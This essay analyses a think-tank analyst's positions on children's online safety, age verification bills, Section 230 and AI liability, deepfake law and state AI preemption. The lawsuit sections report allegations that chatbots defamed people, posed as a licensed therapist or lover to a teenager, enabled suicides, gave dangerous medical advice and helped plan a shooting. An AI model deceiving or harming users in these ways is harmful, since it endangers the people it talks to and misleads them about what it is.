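Johnson prefers to protect children online through tools for parents rather than bans or mandatory age checks. The central proposal in ITIF's *How to Address Children's Online Safety in the United States* (2024) is a "trustworthy child flag". A parent would mark an account on a phone or computer as a child's, and the device would then signal this to apps and websites. Those with age-restricted content would have to check for the signal and block the child. No one would have to prove who they are, and adults would notice no change.

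A site that received the child flag would know that a visitor was a child, which could cause a problem under COPPA. ITIF's *Establish a Child Flag System for Age-Restricted Content* (2024) therefore recommends changing the law so that a general website with, for example, a feedback form would not need parental consent just because it received the flag. Johnson also wants a voluntary industry standard, described in ITIF's *Make Parental Controls Interoperable* (2024), that would let parents set limits once for all of a child's devices.

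Johnson sees an advantage in making the flag optional, since parents have different values and children mature at different ages. But the flag doesn't protect children whose parents never turn it on. She suggests that devices could come with some recommended controls turned on, which would help only on devices identified as being used by a child.

Johnson is skeptical of extending COPPA to teenagers. The COPPA 2.0 bill would cover users aged 13 to 16 and apply when a service should have realized from the circumstances that a user was that young. She expects some services to shut teenagers out and others to collect more data to work out everyone's age. American Action Forum's *Protecting Kids Online* also predicts that looser standards of knowledge would lead platforms to verify identities. Johnson also opposes banning targeted advertising to children, because the ads pay for free games and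 educational material that poorer families rely on. She would rather protect teenagers through a general privacy law that treats their data as sensitive.

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require platforms to protect minors from certain harms. In March 2026, a congressional committee combined it with other bills into the KIDS Act. ITIF's *COPPA 2.0 and KIDS Act Need Fixes* (2026) praised "drastic improvements" to KOSA but called the KIDS Act a step backward because it added age verification and banned disappearing messages for children.

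### How age verification works

The simplest way to check a user's age is to ask for a date of birth. This reveals little about users, but children can lie. Checking a government ID is much more accurate, but a user who uploads one also hands over a name, address and photograph. Unlike a bartender who checks a driver's license, the website might keep a copy. Johnson's 2024 report noted that as many as 7% of Americans have no government ID. The share is higher among young adults, Black and Hispanic people and those on low incomes.

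Johnson thinks a well-designed digital ID would be the best way to verify age online. It could confirm that someone is over 18 without revealing their birth date or anything else about them. Few Americans have one, so she sees AI that estimates age from a photo of someone's face as a reasonable middle option, provided the service deletes the photo afterward. In ITIF's *Research AI Age Estimation* (2024), she asked Congress to fund the technology and have a federal standards agency test it.

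Johnson's 2024 evidence for the accuracy of age estimation came from Yoti, a company that sells it. Yoti reported that its system correctly estimated 99.93% of 13- to 17-year-olds to be under 25, with an average error of 1.4 years for teenagers. That is accurate enough to tell most children from people in their thirties, but much less useful for telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, so many young adults would probably still need to show an ID.

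Any method of identifying children online requires a service to check adults too. EFF's *Age Verification Harms Users of All Ages* (2026) makes this a central objection, and the group opposes every form of age verification. Johnson shares the concern but does not oppose every form. Checking parents is even harder. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) points out that a service may be able to confirm that someone claiming to be a child's parent is an adult, but that this does not establish that they are the parent.

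The check can take place on each website or app, in the app store, or in the device's operating system. Johnson considers checks on each website or app the most burdensome, because users would have to give personal information to many companies with different security practices. An app store could check once, but would not cover websites. The operating system could cover both apps and websites, but would leave a gap for shared computers, such as those in libraries.

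### Four age verification bills in Congress

ITIF's *Congress’ Age Verification Proposals Are Flawed in Different Ways* (2026), which Johnson published in August, compares four federal bills.

| | App Store Accountability Act | Parents Over Platforms Act | Digital Age Assurance Act | Parents Decide Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks age | App store | App store | Operating system | Operating system |
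| Method | Any reasonably accurate one | Any commercially reasonable one | Not specified | Date of birth, verified by a parent |
| Role of parents | Linked account; consent to downloads and purchases | Consent to activities marked as needing guidance | Linked account | Verify the child's date of birth |
| Limits on use of age data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Age check counts as knowledge under COPPA | Yes | No | Yes | No |
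| Limits on targeted ads to minors | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Preempts state law | Fully | Fully | Only where state law conflicts | No |

Johnson endorses none of these bills. She wants an age-check law that covers websites as well as apps, lets companies choose the method, limits what they do with the data and overrides state laws. The two app store bills meet every condition except covering websites. The Digital Age Assurance Act covers websites but lets states pass stricter laws, and the Parents Decide Act neither limits the use of data nor overrides state laws. She also warns that counting an age check as knowledge of a user's age under COPPA would give services a reason to block everyone under 13.

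Her position has changed since 2024, when she offered the child flag as an alternative to age verification. ITIF was still recommending the flag in May 2025, when her colleague Alex Ambrose criticized the federal app store bill in *Federal App Store Accountability Act Won't Protect Kids Online* (2025). Johnson's August 2026 article doesn't mention the flag and focuses on what would make a mandate acceptable. She may have been responding to the spread of age verification laws, which more than half the states now have, according to EFF's *Age Verification Resource Guide* (2026). All four federal bills were pending when she wrote the article, and they face the same January deadline as the SECURE Data Act.

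### The Texas app store case

Texas passed its own App Store Accountability Act in 2025. It requires app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads most apps. National Law Review's *Federal Judge Enjoins Enforcement of Texas App Store Age Verification Law* (2025) reports that a federal judge blocked the law on December 23, nine days before it was due to take effect. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed Texas to enforce it during the appeal. A student group and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked the Supreme Court to reverse that decision.

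ITIF's *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) supported them. It compares app stores to bookstores, which have First Amendment protection because they distribute speech. Partly because users "pay" for free apps with their data, the Fifth Circuit had treated app listings as commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily. The brief argues that nearly every website, including those of charities and news organizations, collects some data, so this reasoning could deny full protection to much of the Internet. The brief represents several organizations and appears to be the one filed by a coalition under NetChoice (2026).

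On July 6 the Supreme Court let Texas enforce the law while the lawsuits continue. NPR's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026) describes an unsigned, unexplained order, while the Associated Press's *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing law requiring age verification* attributes a pair of one-sentence orders to Justice Samuel Alito. Either way, the law's constitutionality remains undecided. Johnson's comparison of the federal bills a month later does not discuss the First Amendment, though one bill would apply a similar system nationwide.

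### The case for age checks

Supporters of age checks argue, and Johnson accepts, that asking children their age does not work. Supporters also argue that parents cannot supervise what they don't know about. The American Center for Law and Justice (ACLJ)'s *Amicus Brief* (2026) in the Texas case links unrestricted access to apps with anxiety, depression and sexual exploitation among young people, although a link does not prove that apps are the cause. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE, 2025) adds that some apps carry misleading age ratings and that children agree to contracts with app companies without their parents' permission.

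In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. *Age Verification Facts vs Myth* (2026), a one-page defense of the federal bills, argues that the ruling clears the way for Congress to act, and that the app store bill regulates transactions rather than content. In response to privacy concerns, the American Principles Project, a conservative advocacy group, says that technology companies already collect huge amounts of data about their users, and that critics should support a national privacy law.

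Johnson does support one. But an ID check creates a verified link between a person's online activity and legal identity, which most companies don't have. She argued in 2024, on free speech grounds, that social media differs from pornography because much of its content is suitable for minors, or even good for them, and because young people have speech rights of their own. The 2025 decision does not address that argument. She also doubts that age checks work, since children can reach the same material through a browser or on foreign websites.

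Johnson's alternative has the same weakness as the parental consent laws, because both rely on parents to pay attention. If parents do nothing, the Texas law stops a child from downloading most apps, while Johnson's flag leaves the child with full access. Supporters of the Texas law can fairly say that it protects more children, but it does so by requiring every adult to prove their age too, which Johnson designed the flag to avoid.

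### Proposals in Britain, Canada, Australia and the EU

Johnson has made similar arguments about policy abroad. In May 2026 she urged the British government not to "regulate in haste" and to favor safer design and parental control over blanket bans, according to ITIF's summaries of her work. In July she criticized a British proposal for nudity-scanning software on children's devices, arguing that it would undermine privacy, anonymity and free speech. Later that month she told Canada's privacy commissioner that age assurance, which includes both estimating and verifying age, should not become a standard condition for using the Internet but could be part of a wider approach. In October she commented on Australia's proposed digital duty of care, asking for narrow rules aimed at demonstrable harms and for strong encryption for users of all ages.

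ITIF took much the same position in the EU in 2024. Biometric Update's *ITIF argues for age estimation, device-level controls in EU Digital Services Act* reports that ITIF told the European Commission that age verification could protect minors but could infringe their rights if poorly designed. Supporting device-level controls is compatible with Johnson's opposition to the British scanning plan, because a child flag reveals to an app only that the user is a child, whereas scanning software has to inspect the child's pictures.

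## AI: liability, deepfakes and state laws

### The 2023 proposal to extend Section 230

Johnson's most detailed argument about AI grew out of her work on Section 230. By April 2023, search engines such as Google and Bing were starting to experiment with generative AI, which produces new content in response to a prompt. In ITIF's *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023), she argued that Section 230 probably did not cover this content and that Congress should amend the law to include it.

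If a blog falsely reports that a local builder committed fraud, a search engine that shows the sentence as a snippet below a link is not liable, because the blogger wrote it. If the search engine's AI repeats the claim in its own answer, the company has helped create the statement. Johnson found it "difficult to imagine" a search engine successfully using Section 230 as a defense in the second case. Cox and Wyden, who wrote the law, had taken the same view, and Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch had hinted at it during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*.

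She made the same prediction in a May 2023 press comment, which ITIF reproduces. She said generative AI "probably won't be considered covered by Section 230" if someone challenges it in court.

She wanted Congress to prevent that outcome because of the cost of lawsuits. A company without Section 230's protection might still win, for example on First Amendment grounds, but it could not get the case dismissed quickly. Johnson expected some companies to spend money on lawyers instead of innovation, and others to raise prices or avoid generative AI.

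Her amendment would shield services and users from liability for content that a system generates automatically from information someone else provided. She compared generative AI to a search engine, since both take a user's input and produce results from outside sources. She admitted that Congress was unlikely to broaden the law soon, given lawmakers' hostility to technology companies.

The comparison works well for the builder because he can sue the blogger whether the claim appears in a snippet or in an accurate AI summary. He would still have a remedy if the search engine were shielded from liability.

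### False statements with no source

A false claim that the AI makes up is a harder case, because there is no blogger to sue. According to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, the law professor Eugene Volokh warned in 2023 that immunity would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". According to an article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, a company should lose immunity if the plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist before the chatbot published it.

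It is unclear whether Johnson's amendment would cover claims that a language model makes up. Language models learn from text that other people wrote, so a company could argue that everything its model produces uses third-party information. If courts instead required an identifiable source for each statement, the amendment would not protect companies from liability for made-up claims, the errors for which they are most clearly responsible.

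Johnson did consider invented claims, but she thought the resulting lawsuits would mostly fail. She wrote that an AI system acts without malice, which public figures must prove to win a defamation case. In American law, "actual malice" means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true. Private people generally have to show only negligence, so the malice standard would not help a company that was careless about what its chatbot said about the builder. A court would also consider what the company knew, so a company that leaves a false answer in place after a complaint is in a weaker position than one that never heard of it.

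For private people, she relied on her expectation that unprompted false statements would be "rare", but she gave no estimate. Even a low error rate can harm many people. A service that gave a billion answers a day and defamed someone in one answer per million would produce 1,000 defamatory answers a day.

A 2026 German case closely resembled her search example. Techdirt's *liability* page reports that the Munich Regional Court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The AI had confused the publishers with disreputable companies and made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter but received no adequate response. The court treated the overview as Google's own content, unlike an ordinary list of search results. Johnson had made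 the same distinction in 2023, though German law has no bearing on Section 230.

### Defamation cases in American courts

One early American case supports her view that these lawsuits would be costly even when they failed. According to AI Standard of Care, a website about AI liability, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been accused of defrauding and embezzling from a nonprofit. A Georgia court refused to dismiss the case, so OpenAI had to keep litigating until it won a ruling in May 2025.

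The conservative activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google can also go forward. He alleges that its Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. A Delaware judge issued the ruling on July 24, 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The judge applied ordinary defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later.

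Starbuck claims that Google deliberately biased its AI against him, and says the chatbot told him so. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this as a theory for proving actual malice. The judge called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. A chatbot's account of its own programming is weak evidence, since the chatbot may have invented it. Still, the ruling shows that Johnson's point about malice does not guarantee that a lawsuit will end early, even when the plaintiff is well known.

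A federal court in California addressed Section 230 more directly in *Bouck v. Meta* (2026). The law does not protect a company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) explains. The court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Meta's generative AI tools for advertisers could make the company a creator of unlawful ads. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter caution that the court assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true and that its decision does not bind other courts. The decision is consistent with Johnson's prediction but does not settle the question.

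Even if Congress adopted Johnson's amendment, it might help companies less than she hoped. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's editor, Mike Masnick, sharply criticized the ruling on the site's *section 230* page. He considers the early dismissal of bad cases the law's main benefit, and Johnson wanted to extend that benefit to AI.

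### Lawsuits over chatbots' effects on users

Many of the later lawsuits are not about defamation. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleges that Character.AI programmed its chatbots to present themselves as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover". The companies argued that the First Amendment protects what the chatbots say, but a federal judge let the case proceed in May 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found it plausible that the defendants owed users a duty of care. The court did not yet decide whether they could defend themselves as publishers.

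Other plaintiffs have sued OpenAI:

- The parents of Adam Raine filed a complaint in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had enabled their son's suicide over several months, as Brown Political Review describes.
- A Florida pastor alleges that dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).
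- A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

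Johnson's 2023 article concentrated on defamation, and her two reassurances do little to answer these cases. A claim that a company designed a product carelessly does not require proof of malice, and the plaintiffs are mostly private people. Her amendment might not stop the cases either, because it would cover liability for content, while Garcia's claims concern the product's design and the risks its makers should have foreseen. A court would have to decide whether design can be separated from content when the product consists of conversation.

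### The dispute over immunity for AI

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued against immunity before the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026. In *Learning From Section 230*, he holds developers largely responsible for a model's output because they choose the training data, adjust the model and decide how to deploy it. He urged Congress to sunset Section 230, but acknowledged that current law may still protect platforms that merely host users' AI-generated posts. He also argued that Congress should not grant broad immunity to an industry whose development it cannot predict, because immunity becomes very hard to repeal once the industry is powerful.

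Some lawyers think existing law protects AI companies. The law firm Crowell & Moring bases this argument on decisions that protected platforms' recommendation features. Law professor Jess Miers argued in March 2023 that ChatGPT was much like an ordinary search engine, a comparison Johnson also made a month later. Miers has since moved away from that view. She told Reason that chatbots express their developers' "own editorial framing", which makes the developers at least partly creators of the content.

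In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed to exclude generative AI from Section 230 altogether. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill, according to Fortune (2025). In a letter published by the R Street Institute (2023), ten organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had warned that the bill was far too broad. It would have removed protection from any claim involving the "use or provision" of generative AI, so a social network might have become liable for a user's post just because it offered grammar suggestions. The letter is a good argument against the bill, but not for Johnson's amendment. The organizations acknowledged that even supporters of Section 230 disagree about whether the law covers AI output.

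Miers now favors a new immunity designed for AI. She thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable if it took reasonable precautions and a user deliberately got around them. Such an immunity would address one of Johnson's main worries, that people will trick a chatbot into defaming someone and then sue. It would still leave a remedy for people defamed by a chatbot that wasn't tricked.

### The DEFIANCE Act

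Johnson is usually wary of private lawsuits, but she supports the DEFIANCE Act, which would give people a new right to sue over sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images) made of them without their consent. The Senate passed the bill on January 13, 2026. Her statement that day was headlined *The DEFIANCE Act Shows How to Govern AI Without Overreach* (ITIF (2026)).

A victim could sue anyone who knowingly made the image, shared it, asked for and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The defendant must have known the victim did not consent, or recklessly ignored the possibility. Labeling the image as fake would be no defense. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks the bill, lists damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the image is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims could instead claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits.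 They would have ten years to sue and could do so under a pseudonym.

ITIF argues for the bill on the grounds that it targets the people who make and spread the images, so platforms have no new reason to remove lawful speech. Johnson defends the same division of responsibility in Section 230. The bill also addresses one harmful use of AI and does not regulate how companies build their models. By contrast, the NO FAKES Act, a bill on AI copies of people's voices and likenesses, would make platforms liable for up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026).

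The DEFIANCE Act departs from two of Johnson's usual preferences by relying on private lawsuits and by leaving in place state laws that protect victims at least as much. The first departure is easier to explain because the bill requires proof that the defendant knew of or ignored the lack of consent, while the Illinois biometric suits she criticizes did not require proof of harm. Her support for the bill suggests she can accept stronger state laws in some cases.

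Senator Cynthia Lummis criticized an earlier version in 2024 as too broad, saying that platforms making good-faith efforts to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits. Section 230 would probably still protect a platform that only hosts the images. The liability of a company whose AI tool makes them is less certain, because a court would have to decide whether the company made them "knowingly". Johnson's 2023 amendment could give that company another defense if the tool worked from a photograph that a user supplied. A right to sue is also little help to a victim if the person responsible cannot be identified or has no money.

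As of December 2, 2026, the House had not voted on the bill, despite support from groups as different as OpenAI and the anti-sexual violence organization RAINN. On November 17, Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist, returned to the Capitol to press for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who sponsors the House version, blames the delay on her name being on it (DeFrank 2026, *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*). The digital rights group Fight for the Future says in its appeal *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that the decision now rests with House Speaker Mike Johnson. The bill faces the same January deadline as the SECURE Data Act.

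### Preemption of state AI laws

On most other AI rules, Johnson wants Congress to override the states. She says Congress made a mistake in 2025 when it removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a spending bill. Republicans tried again to preempt state laws that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). By June 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn was reportedly negotiating a deal with the White House that would combine preemption with the Kids Online Safety Act, the federal app store bill and the NO FAKES Act.

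Johnson objected to the deal in an ITIF statement. She supports preemption because she thinks it would prevent differing state rules and help the United States compete in AI, and she considers existing laws "flexible enough to govern AI effectively". But she thinks the other bills are flawed and that tying them to preemption could sabotage the debate on each. She therefore argues that Congress should pass preemption on its own.

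A separate bill would be cleaner, but it would give opponents of preemption little in return for their votes. A month later, Johnson defended a privacy bill partly because it included compromises. She seems less willing to compromise here, perhaps because the concessions would be entire laws on other subjects.

Whether existing law is enough depends on which laws Congress would leave in place. Starbuck is suing under state defamation law, and much negligence law also comes from the states. If preemption removed only laws written specifically for AI, courts could keep applying these older rules. Carson argues that the proposals so far would also prevent states from applying their general liability and consumer protection laws to AI. Johnson does not say in her short statement which state laws she would preempt. Her confidence in existing law also fits poorly with her 2023 article, in which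 she wanted Congress to shield AI companies from some of that law.

Carson objects more broadly that preemption without federal rules settles who may govern AI but not how. He would accept preemption only with a federal framework, which could include independent audits and mandatory liability insurance. The Knight First Amendment Institute has called sweeping preemption "a shortsighted mistake" and says it raises constitutional concerns. It wants Congress to protect safety research and privacy and to limit the government's own use of AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has fought every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025 and argues that neither the president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

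A draft bill released on June 4, 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)) and require audits of the leading AI companies twice a year. Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

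Congress has still not passed a general preemption of state AI laws. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democratic gains in the November midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. Such a standard might include the kind of new federal rules that Johnson considers unnecessary.

### Flock cameras and distrust of AI

In an October 2026 article, Johnson blames the backlash against Flock's roadside cameras on growing opposition to AI and federal law enforcement, not on the cameras themselves. ITIF wrote in its summary that they were "in the wrong place at the wrong time". The cameras use AI to record license plates and other features of passing cars, and police can search the stored data.

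Denver's experience partly supports her view. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports that the city dropped Flock in February 2026 after intense protests but then hired a competitor, Axon. Denver presumably would not have hired another vendor if it objected to the technology itself.

Other evidence suggests that people also object to what the cameras make possible. In Reynoldsburg, Ohio, an internal investigation found that one officer had used the system more than 40 times to track a former domestic partner. WHYY's *The surveillance state got creepier* reports that 69 police officials have been accused of or charged with misusing the data. The officers could misuse the data only because the system had collected it, so these cases are about the cameras as well as trust.

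Opposition to Flock also extends beyond critics of the Trump administration's law enforcement. Lago Vista, a Texas community that Trump won by 20 points, voted unanimously to end its Flock contract. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union said in OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) that he was seeing opposition from the left, centrists and Trump supporters. De Dora and Villegas Bravo (2026) write in *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance* that more than 130 cities had ended their contracts by late September. They see Flock as part of the larger problem of governments relying on private companies for surveillance. Coin Center, a policy group, also doubts that Flock simply encountered a disgruntled public at the wrong time.

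### AI subjects covered by her colleagues

Other analysts write most of ITIF's work on AI. Daniel Castro, Hodan Omaar and Michelle Lopes Maldonado have signed most of its general statements, and Alex Ambrose covers companion chatbots, which offer users conversation and emotional support. In *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, Ambrose (2026) opposed a Senate bill that would keep minors from using them. Ambrose preferred transparency and better parental controls, and criticized the bill for not preempting state laws. These positions closely match Johnson's approach to children's safety, but they are not evidence of her view of companion chatbots.

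Johnson has no documented position on AI alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) or on the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe. She mentions neither in her June 2026 statement on preemption.
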